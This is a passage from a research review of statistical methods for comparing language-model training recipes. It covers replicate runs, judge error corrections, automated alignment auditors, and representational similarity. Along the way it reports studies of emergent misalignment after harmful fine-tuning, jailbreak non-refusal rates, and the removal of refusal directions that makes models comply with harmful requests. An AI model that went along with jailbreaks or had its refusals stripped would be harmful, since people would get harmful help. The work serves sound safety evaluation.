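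The study also compared old and new answers from the models still available. Over about three months, the JS divergence between them averaged 0.031 bits per category. Random halves of the same data differed by 0.028 bits, so almost all of the apparent drift was plug-in bias. The true JS divergence in the deception example is only 0.003 bits, about a tenth of that bias.

### Comparing recipes through pairs of runs

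To learn whether two recipes produce different distributions, researchers need to compare the divergence between runs of different recipes with the divergence between runs of the same recipe. Suppose they train five runs with each recipe and collect the same number of responses from every run, on the same prompts. The ten runs form 45 pairs, 20 within a recipe and 25 between recipes. The test statistic is the average divergence between recipes minus the average within them.

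With MMD, this subtraction leaves, on average, exactly the MMD between the two recipes' overall response distributions. This is because a between-recipe pair reflects the difference between the recipes plus the spread of runs around each recipe's average, while within-recipe pairs reflect only the spread. With a plug-in measure such as JS divergence, the subtraction also removes most of the bias, as long as both recipes' responses are about equally varied.

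The 45 divergences aren't independent, because each run appears in nine of them. If one run happens to write unusually short responses, all nine of its divergences may be large. An ordinary t-test on the pairs would treat that one chance difference as nine separate pieces of evidence.

Researchers should therefore permute the recipe labels of whole runs, so that relabeling a run also relabels every pair that includes it. With five runs per condition, the p-value can't fall below 0.008. Rauba and colleagues similarly shuffle responses rather than similarity scores, because scores that share a response are correlated. When runs share a base model, researchers again need to restrict the shuffles. If both recipes use that base model, they should swap labels only among its runs. Otherwise, they should move the labels of its runs together.

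Reporting the two within-recipe averages separately shows whether a significant result might come from a difference in scatter.

In the One-Word Census, Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared unusual answers, and a simple test flagged 259 pairs. But two models that both tend to avoid popular answers will overlap without any special connection. After Parikh controlled for how often each model avoided the most popular answer and how far down the list it then went, no pair stood out. Pooling the pairs by family did reveal a resemblance, since 56 of 93 models had a relative as their nearest neighbor, compared with 43 expected.

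### Finding differences and putting them into words

A divergence measures how much two response distributions differ but doesn't describe the difference. Several recent methods use language models to describe it, then test each description on new data.

Kempf and colleagues collected one response from each of two models to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences in each pair of responses, software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". A judge then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts without knowing which model the hypothesis named. Frequency is the share of prompts where the judge saw the behavior, and accuracy is how often, on those prompts, the judge picked the model named in the hypothesis.

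When applied to a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method found that the model gave harmful advice more often than the original. This difference had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 prompts, so the true accuracy could be as low as 84%. A difference in length had a frequency of 82.6%, with responses averaging 68 tokens for one model and 496 for the other. Descriptions can therefore reveal a rare difference that a single divergence would hide behind a common one.

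The method can't detect a trait that the prompts don't elicit. For example, it missed the hidden trait of a Gemma model trained to assume its user was a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) add stricter statistics. They group prompts by topic and split each group, so that no prompt is used both to create a hypothesis and to test it. A language model reads 20 pairs of responses and describes one possible difference. Another model then reads single responses to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, checks whether the scores differ between the models, and a correction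 limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

To test the method, they instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona. At least one hypothesis identified the persona in every trial, across 36 personas and four repetitions. A response from one copy outscored a response from the other 94% of the time on the topic where the hypothesis arose, and 88% of the time on other topics. Real changes were harder to describe. The same-topic figure was 74% on one set of prompts for a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, and 63% for a model with edited facts.

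Testing on new data is essential because language models readily report patterns from a few examples. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior patterns in single models and found that 40% to 95% of the patterns reported by existing methods were false. Using half of each method's budget to test its proposals on new queries reduced the share of false discoveries to about the 10% target, but it also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. Their own method, DISCO, loses fewer true discoveries because it doesn't require researchers to fix the number of hypotheses in advance.

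These methods validate their findings on new prompts, not on new training runs, so attributing a confirmed difference to a recipe still takes replicates.

### Screening with divergences, measuring with rates

A divergence is a good screen when researchers don't know what might have changed and expect little or no change, such as when a developer compresses a model or moves it to new hardware. Model Equality Testing cost less than $1 per audit and needed no list of behaviors. A large divergence is a reason to look more closely, and the description methods can suggest where.

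Screening that finds no difference between models doesn't rule out a change in rare behaviors. The test used 250 responses per model, so a behavior that occurs in 1% of responses would appear two or three times. Deception could therefore increase greatly while the divergence stays unchanged.

Measuring the rate of a specific behavior is better than measuring a divergence when researchers already know which disposition matters, especially if it is rare or if a decision depends on the direction of the change. A divergence does not show whether a model has become more or less deceptive. With accurate labels, about 1,060 responses per model are enough to distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.1% rate with 80% power, however much the models differ in style. Researchers can use both measures by screening for differences with a divergence on one set of prompts, defining a specific behavior from any difference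 they find, and measuring its rate on new prompts in several replicates of each training recipe.

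## How much error does a model judge add?

The sample sizes in earlier sections assume that every label is correct, but judges make mistakes. When a behavior is rare, even a judge that is right about 99% of the time can make a twofold difference between two models look much smaller.

### From transcript to rate

A judge takes a transcript and a rubric, a written description of the behavior to look for, and returns a label or a score. WildGuard, the main judge in the refusal study of 150 models, labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses it and whether the response is harmful. Other judges give scores, as with the jailbreak rubric in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which assigns 1 to a clear refusal, 2 to 4 to a refusal that still gives some hedged help, 5 to 7 to meaningful partial help and 8 to 10 to concrete help.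 Researchers turn scores into a rate by choosing a threshold and calculating the share of responses that reach it.

A judge can give the same transcript a 6 on one call and a 7 on the next. This randomness makes scores noisier, but it averages out over many transcripts. A judge can also have the same bias toward every model, such as often mistaking polite refusals for compliance. Such a bias shifts all the rates and usually shrinks the gaps between them, but two models with the same true rate will still get the same reported rate on average.

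Judge bias that differs between models is more dangerous, because it can make models that behave the same appear different. If one recipe teaches a model to refuse in an unusual style that the judge often mistakes for compliance, the recipes will seem to differ even if their models refuse equally often.

### Why false alarms matter most for rare behaviors

A judge's sensitivity is the share of bad responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is θ, then

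reported rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose two models have true rates of 0.5% and 1%, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. For the 0.5% model, the judge flags 0.45% of responses correctly and 0.995% wrongly, so it reports 1.45%, and more than two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. For the 1% model it reports 1.89%. The table compares this judge with three others, using the usual power formula:

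| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rates | Ratio | Responses per model (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.50% and 1.00% | 2.0 | 4,700 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.45% and 1.89% | 1.3 | 13,000 |
| 100% | 99% | 1.50% and 1.99% | 1.3 | 11,000 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.55% and 1.00% | 1.8 | 6,000 |

Cutting the judge's false alarms tenfold removes most of the error it adds, whereas catching every bad response barely reduces that error. Almost all the responses are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more flags than the bad responses do.

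Suppose that both models have a true rate of 0.5%, but the judge's specificity is 99% on one and 98% on the other. The measured rates would then be 1.45% and 2.44%. With about 3,000 responses per model, a test would have an 80% chance of finding this nonexistent difference significant. Collecting more responses would make the false result look more certain.

### Correcting a rate with human labels

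If researchers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the equation above for θ. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 1% model, this gives (0.0189 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.01. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. A small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator.

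In practice, researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also labeled, and the uncertainty in those estimates belongs in the final interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + (1−θ)² *q*₀(1−*q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1−*q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *p* is the reported rate from *n* responses, *q*₀ is the specificity estimated from *m*₀ harmless responses and *q*₁ is the sensitivity estimated from *m*₁ bad ones. Take the 1% model with 13,000 judged responses, and suppose that people have labeled 500 harmless and 100 bad responses. The standard error is 0.51 points. Leaving out the uncertainty in the human labels would give 0.13. About 93% of the variance comes from having only 500 harmless examples, and the rule that Lee and colleagues derive for dividing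 the labeling effort would call for about 16 harmless examples per bad one.

In their simulations with a much weaker judge (90% sensitivity and 70% specificity), intervals based on raw judge labels almost never contained the true rate, while corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time.

Correcting a comparison is simpler if the judge has the same error rates on both models. The specificity terms cancel, and the corrected difference is the reported difference divided by *J*. But its standard error is also divided by *J*, so the correction restores the size of the difference but not the statistical power. Comparing 0.5% with 1% still requires 13,000 responses per model.

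With several runs per recipe, researchers often use the same human labels to correct every run. Any error in those labels shifts all the runs together, so it does not show up in the spread between runs or shrink with more runs. Researchers therefore have to add its variance separately when reporting a recipe's rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic trade-off: a small set of human labels gives a noisy estimate, and a large set of judge labels gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference combines them. In a refined version called PPI++, the estimate is

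human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the labeled sample)

The term in parentheses shows whether the labeled sample happened to contain more or fewer flagged responses than usual, and the estimate adjusts for that. The original method sets λ to 1. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance. For a poor judge, that value is close to 0, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels.

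For the 1% model and the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, suppose that people label 2,000 randomly chosen responses and the judge labels an unlimited number:

| Method | Approximate standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.22 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.26 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.23 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.48 | 0.17 |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge, while PPI++ is as precise as using about 3,500 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit on the correction in Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses. For all seven judges, the corrected estimates had higher variance than estimates made directly from the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, one of those judges was accurate enough to help.

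They still prefer Rogan-Gladen, because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the behavior is more common in the labeled responses than in the responses being tested. Rogan-Gladen requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in both sets, though that can be a strong assumption when comparing models.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption on questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma (*J* of 0.09) than Qwen (0.38):

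| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse. Only PPI++ clearly got the direction of the difference right, but its interval still missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference in *J*, with intervals for both. But failing to detect a difference in judge error is weak evidence that there is none. On math questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap of 8.9 points.

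Labeling a random sample of responses from each condition largely avoids both problems, because every correction uses responses from the models it applies to. The sample needs to be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label next.

### How large the errors are in practice

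*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often model judges disagree with themselves. Two small OpenAI models scored two responses to each of 29 questions 50 times, on a scale of 1 to 10. Within-question variance, which came from the judges' own randomness, made up 44.7% of the variance in scores. That share is high partly because the responses were all good, averaging 9.3 to 9.4, so there was little real variation between them. The random error in a single score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. This makes it hard to tell an 8 from a 9 on one transcript, but adds only about 0.02 points to the standard error of an average over 1,000 transcripts.

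Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. When the two judges had to choose the better response, a temperature of zero cut the share of choices that went against their usual preference from 13.3% to 2.8% for one and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared six judges with a program that checks whether an agent called the right software tools. Temperature changed the judges' agreement with the program by at most a quarter of a point.

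Task difficulty mattered far more. On hard requests without a reference answer, all six judges scored between 77% and 82% agreement, whatever their size. Difficulty could therefore bias a comparison of recipes. If one recipe produces subtler cheating than another, the judge will probably detect a smaller share of it.

Human audits can reveal much larger errors than repeated judging does. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two researchers labeled 400 responses to jailbreak prompts without seeing the judge's labels, then settled their disagreements. They counted 29.7% of the responses as non-refusals, while the judge counted 54.9%. The judge caught 97.7% of the real non-refusals, but only about half of its non-refusal labels were right. These figures imply a specificity of roughly 63%.

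Chang and colleagues corrected the rates by multiplying them by the share of non-refusal labels that the audit confirmed, using one factor for each source of prompts. This lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28% (95% interval 23% to 32%). It gives a reasonable average, but a common factor cannot recover the true ratio between two models' rates. In the example with true rates of 0.5% and 1%, people would confirm 31% of one model's flags and 48% of the other's, and multiplying both reported rates by the same number would leave the ratio at 1.3 rather than the true 2.

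The audit covered about 16 responses per data recipe, too few to show whether the judge's errors depended on the recipe. The measured share of correct non-refusal labels ranged from 1% to 89% across recipes, but chance alone could produce a spread that wide, and a test found no significant dependence (*p* = 0.32).

The judge gave two of the four separately labeled models mentioned earlier the same non-refusal rate, 49.3%, though they came from different pretraining runs. The human labels gave 26.7% and 33.9%, but with fewer than 300 responses per model, the difference between those two rates could be chance.

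Human labels have biases too. In the 400-response audit, the researchers disagreed 28 times about whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 27 of those cases the same researcher called it a refusal.

### Thresholds and the choice of judge

The threshold also affects a reported rate. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless data that led them to misbehave in other contexts. Their judge scored misalignment from 0 to 100, and they counted scores of 70 or more as misaligned. On questions about gender equality, misalignment rates rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Varying the threshold from 50 to 90 changed the rates, but they still rose after fine-tuning.

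An effect that large will hold at most reasonable thresholds, but smaller effects may not. Imagine that 10% of model A's responses score between 50 and 69 and 1% score higher, compared with 2% and 3% for model B. A looks worse with a threshold of 50, at 11% against 5%, but B looks worse with a threshold of 70, at 3% against 1%. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before seeing the results and publish the distribution of scores.

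The choice of judge can affect scores as much as the text being scored. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of corporate earnings calls for qualities such as sentiment and integrity. On average, 34% of the variance in scores came from some transcripts scoring higher than others across models, 33% from some models giving consistently higher scores than others, and the remaining 32% from differences between models that varied by transcript.

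If researchers use one judge throughout, its general harshness or leniency cancels out of a comparison, but its reactions to particular kinds of text may still distort the result, so a second judge is useful. More detailed instructions may not fix the problem. When the prompt gave an explicit rule for counting specific words, the models' rankings agreed less, with an average correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.52 over all the measures.

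### When a model also runs the test

Automated auditors add another source of variation. In Anthropic's Petri, a model called the auditor receives a short instruction, invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test, often with simulated tools. (Petri's users call the instruction a "seed", but it is unrelated to the random seeds used in training.) A judge then scores the transcript. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the judge scores the worst behavior anywhere in the conversation, so longer conversations give a model more chances to get a bad score.

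Two audits with the same instruction can differ because the auditor may create a different scenario, apply more pressure or stop sooner. The auditor also responds to what the tested model writes, so a small early difference can lead to a very different conversation.

Using the same instructions for every model removes part of this variation, as using the same prompts does, but the auditor still improvises. Researchers can remove more by having the auditor write each scenario once and replaying it to all the models, though fixed messages cannot adapt to a model's answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, do something similar with Bloom, another automated auditing tool. They change something at a chosen point in a recorded conversation and rerun the model from there, so both versions share the same beginning.

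*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) pairs audits by instruction to compare four ways of preparing training data. It uses 100 instructions for each of 15 failure modes, or 1,500 audits per model. The mean scores of the four fine-tuned models ranged from 2.91 to 3.04 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.82 for the original model. The researchers warn that the 1,500 paired differences are not independent, because scores cluster by failure mode. An analysis by failure mode has 15 independent units. They also fine-tuned only one model on each version of the data, so the audits can show differences between these models but not whether the ways of preparing data would differ across repeated training runs.

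Auditors can also leave gaps in the data. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of how the context given to an auditor affects its results, excluded some comparisons because one auditor model refused, in all but one condition, to test for harmful compliance. If an auditor refuses or abandons more conversations with one recipe's models than with another's, the remaining transcripts are not comparable.

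### A working design

The same judge should label every run, with its model version, prompt, temperature and threshold held fixed. Ideally, researchers should collect all the transcripts first, then have the judge label them together in random order. If an earlier study used another version of the judge, researchers should rejudge the old transcripts instead of reusing the old labels. The judge should not see model names, recipe names or other identifiers of the condition. Hiding them prevents bias from the identifiers, but not from a recognizable writing style.

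For a rare behavior, people should read every response the judge flags. In the example of 0.5% and 1%, removing the false alarms leaves confirmed rates of 0.45% and 0.9%, which restores the ratio of 2. The number of responses needed per model falls from 13,000 to about 5,200, and people read only about 170 flagged responses across the two models.

A human audit should also include unflagged responses, because the judge may miss more bad behavior from one recipe than from another. The sample should cover every run, and the people labeling it should not know which model wrote a response or what the judge decided.

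A second judge, preferably from another developer, helps find these misses. In an earlier audit of 1,200 responses, Chang and colleagues drew 40% of the sample from cases where their two judges disagreed. WildGuard was right in about 40% of those cases. When the judges agreed, they were right 91% to 95% of the time, so agreement makes a label more likely to be correct but doesn't guarantee it. Oversampling disagreements requires weighting each response by how many similar ones it represents. WildGuard's accuracy in that audit was 76% without weights and 88% with them.

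Researchers should then repeat the whole comparison with the second judge's labels. If the difference between recipes disappears or changes direction, they should settle the disagreement with human labels instead of choosing the judge whose answer they prefer.

Replicate runs help with some judge errors but not others. If the judge is harsher on some runs than on others regardless of recipe, the extra variation appears in the spread between runs, and a test that uses the run as its unit already accounts for it. If the judge is harsher on everything one recipe produces, the bias looks like an effect of the recipe, however many runs there are. Detecting this bias requires human labels from both conditions, and many are needed when specificity is high. Distinguishing a specificity of 99% from 98% with 80% power takes about 2,300 harmless responses per condition.

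## Can similarity of internal representations stand in for behavior?

A language model processes a prompt through layers of artificial neurons, whose output values are called activations. The activations at one layer make up the model's representation of the prompt. Researchers with access to the weights can read activations directly. A single pass through the model is enough to measure them, because they barely change when the pass is repeated, whereas estimating how likely a behavior is on one prompt takes many responses. Activations might also show that a model is close to complying with a request, even if it has refused every time so far.

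Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as the words of a cautious one. A few directions in the model's activations (weighted combinations of neurons) captured most of the difference between the two readings. The model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, but adding these directions to its activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut the resulting misalignment from 27.7% to zero. However, the directions were already present in a model that behaved well, so finding them shows that a model could misbehave but doesn't show that it tends to.

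### Why neurons do not line up

Neuron 500 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another. Shuffling a layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change any output, so nothing in training ties a feature to the same neuron in every run. Features are also often spread over many neurons, and two runs can spread the same feature differently.

In this made-up example, three models with two neurons each read four prompts:

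| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about cooking | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Harmful, about cooking | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Harmless, about chemistry | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) | (−3, 0) |
| Harmful, about chemistry | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, 0) |

Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees. Both separate the prompts in the same way, but their first neurons are uncorrelated, and so are their second neurons. Model C no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

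Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching neurons. For each model, it measures how similar every pair of prompts looks, then compares the two sets of similarities. The usual linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two models' activations, with a row for each prompt and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. The symbol ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the representations match apart from rotation and scale.

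For A and B, the numerator and denominator are both 1,312, so CKA is 1. For A and C, CKA is 36²/(36.2 × 36), or 0.994. The harm feature accounts for 10% of the variance in A's activations, but deleting it lowers CKA by only 0.006, because CKA squares each feature's variance, which gives the larger topic feature much more weight.

Other measures ignore different changes:

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
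|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities between pairs of prompts | Rotation, reordering of neurons, overall scale |
| Representational similarity analysis | Usually the ranking of distances between pairs of prompts | The same, plus any change that keeps the ranking |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | The best-correlated combinations of neurons | Any invertible linear transformation |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | What remains after fitting the best rotation | Rotation and reordering, and scale if normalized |
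| Linear regression | How well one model's activations predict the other's | Any invertible linear change to the predicting model |
| Cosine between trait directions | The angle between two directions for one trait | Everything unrelated to the trait |

Averaging the canonical correlations would give A and C a score of only 0.5, because the harm feature counts as much as the topic feature. This equal weighting makes CCA sensitive to small features, including noise. Procrustes falls in between, with a squared distance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2. The cosine in the last row makes sense only if the two models use the same coordinates, as fine-tuned versions of one base model roughly do.

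### Do similar representations mean similar behavior?

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer explains the whole difference. But a similarity measure may ignore the change that matters, as CKA nearly does with model C. Models can also behave alike while representing prompts differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that pairs of models with near-perfect scores on its own measure almost always had similar accuracy, but so did many pairs with low scores.

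Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran an early test of whether these measures track behavior. They compared versions of BERT pretrained with different seeds. Under projection-weighted CCA, a common variant, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA had the opposite weakness of not being sensitive enough. The researchers had to delete the smallest 97% of the components of BERT's last layer before its CKA distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between seeds. By then, the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) at judging sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

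They then took the most accurate model in each collection as a reference and checked whether models with more distant representations also differed more from it in accuracy. The rank correlations for BERT were:

| What varied | Test of behavior | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
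| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

All three measures did well when the representations differed drastically, but they had little or no predictive value in the last two rows, which are closest to a comparison of replicates. One possible reason is that accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from zero to nearly 60%, while accuracy on the antonym and number tests varied less. The measures also failed on 100 image classifiers that differed only in seed, with correlations of about 0.05 on corrupted images.

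In a larger benchmark, *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) evaluated 24 similarity measures using six tests on language, image and graph models. No measure was best in every case. CKA ranked first for language models, but eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models.

Two of the tests used ten models that differed only in seed. For BERT models that classify movie reviews, dissimilarity measured by CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in the models' outputs on individual reviews, but −0.06 with differences in overall accuracy. For Jaccard similarity, which checks whether each review has the same nearest neighbors in both models, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.17. For projection-weighted CCA, both were below −0.3, so pairs that it rated as more alike tended to differ more. These correlations are uncertain because they come from overlapping pairs of only ten models.

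The shortcut test comes closest to measuring a disposition. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of models on data with an added feature that gave away the right answer, much as a flawed software test lets a model pass without solving the problem. The feature was more reliable for some groups than for others. The researchers then tested whether similarity measures could separate the groups, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. CKA scored 1.00 on an image model and a graph model but 0.38 on BERT, where the best measures reached only 0.64.

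*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that a combination of measures identified related vision models better than any single measure. Such a combination is useful for tracing where a model came from, but related models can still have different dispositions.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the PolyPythias pretraining runs for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and topics. Within each model size, the probes' accuracy was similar across seeds and developed similarly during training, yet the runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers. Equal probe accuracy means that the representations contain similar amounts of information about language, but the runs may use that information differently. The researchers also measured angles between the subspaces that the probes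 relied on at successive checkpoints of the same run. These angles fell to about 20 degrees late in training, which shows that representations stabilize within a run but doesn't show that different runs develop the same ones.

### Refusal inside different pretraining runs

For dispositions, comparing how models represent one trait is more promising than comparing their whole representations. The most thorough attempt is an appendix to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which examines how the models refuse. The researchers computed each model's refusal direction at a given layer and token position by taking its average activations on 256 harmful instructions and subtracting its average on 256 harmless ones.

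One study compared refusal directions in 12 models, built from three pretraining runs of one data recipe with four post-training seeds each. Directions from models that shared a pretraining run were nearly parallel, with a mean cosine of 0.947. Between pretraining runs the mean was −0.021, which is what unrelated directions would give.

The runs may still refuse in related ways, because their coordinates differ. Removing a model's own refusal direction raised its average non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%, while removing another run's direction did almost nothing. Chang and colleagues then fitted a rotation between the two models' activations on other instructions and applied it to the other run's direction. Removing this rotated direction had, on average, 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. With a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts, the effect was only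 4%.

The rotation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears from these figures. About half of the data used to fit it came from chat-format tokens that are the same in every prompt. Without those tokens, the fit aligned the directions much less well for models from one of the three pretraining runs, with cosines of 0.12 to 0.30 instead of 0.92 to 0.96. Chang and colleagues conclude that a refusal direction can be carried from one run to another, but they do not conclude that it becomes the other model's own direction.

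*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives another reason not to use directions from one run in another. It took directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one seed of a small Pythia model and added them to models trained with other seeds. The output distributions of those models changed 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. Chang and colleagues saw no such effect when they removed directions instead of adding them.

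Researchers can also avoid the coordinate problem by measuring how far each prompt's activation lies along a model's own refusal direction. These measurements, called projections, can be compared between models on the same prompts without any rotation. If one model has a larger projection on a prompt than another, it should also refuse that prompt more often.

Chang and colleagues tested this on 72 pairs of models, each pair from two pretraining runs of the same recipe. After correcting for noise, the correlation between differences in projection and differences in refusal was 0.31 at the layer and token position where the refusal direction passed the screening tests in the most models. It was 0.58 at a later layer, on the last token before the response. They had picked the later location using the original 12 models and registered it before testing it on the 72 pairs, which came from 24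 other data recipes. Differences in projection at that location account for about a third of the variance across prompts in how much more one run refuses than the other.

They also tested whether the projection affects refusal by changing a model's projection on each prompt to match another run's. This raised the correlation between the two models' refusal profiles about half the way (49%, 95% interval 47% to 52%) from the level expected for different pretraining runs to the level expected for a shared one. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts moved the two profiles further apart. The experiment covers one data recipe and models with one billion parameters, but it is good evidence that the projection influences refusal.

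The same appendix shows that a representation measure can identify a model's pretraining run very well but be a poor guide to the model's disposition. At some layers and positions, models from the same pretraining run had much more similar projections than models from different runs, but those projections had almost no relation to refusal.

Chang and colleagues tried to measure harmfulness separately by calculating a "harm direction" from the last token of each instruction, but the direction probably measured punctuation more than harm. Of the harmful example instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of the last token explained at least 97% of the variation in projections onto the direction. Those projections correlated at about 0.99 between pretraining runs in 21 of 25 data recipes, but this is probably not good evidence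 that the runs represent harm similarly.

### Predicting emergent misalignment

Models are easier to compare when they share a base model. Nadaf compared three models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The models shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected by chance.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three similar fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model. They ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between tokens, by how strongly each one pushed activations toward misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models, while even one shared head would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Replacing each model's top five heads with their original versions reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%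 for the financial model but only from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical one. These rates come from nine prompts. Each dataset had only one fine-tuned model, so the study can't show whether a replicate would rely on the same heads.

A model's activations before fine-tuning can partly predict how it will behave afterward. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on evaluation questions, then fine-tuned it on narrow harmful data and scored its answers. A regression on the earlier activations explained 20% to 50% of the variance in scores on held-out questions. This could help researchers choose questions that are likely to reveal a problem. But replicates that start from the same base model have identical activations before fine-tuning, so this method can't predict which replicate will behave worse.

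Changes in the weights are another possible warning sign. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the path of a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights trained while the base model stays unchanged. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At each step, they calculated the cosine between the directions from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. A cosine of −1 means training is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed.

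The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment did not rise at the same time. In later phases the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. Gradient norms, which measure the size of the loss gradient for each batch, were also unreliable. They were lower during training on safe advice but did not clearly spike when misalignment began. The study covers only one base model, so the signal may still work in others, but researchers would need to check it on their own models before using it in place of behavioral tests.

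### Noise floors and the number of runs

Two models can have a CKA score of 0.9 even when their internal representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, with a fixed number of prompts, estimated CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider, whatever their true similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes this to the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions with substantial variation, rather than the number of neurons. For unrelated random activations with *p* equally important dimensions and *n* prompts, the expected score is about *p*/(*n*+*p*). With 2,000 dimensions, that is 0.95 on 100 prompts and 0.17 on 10,000.

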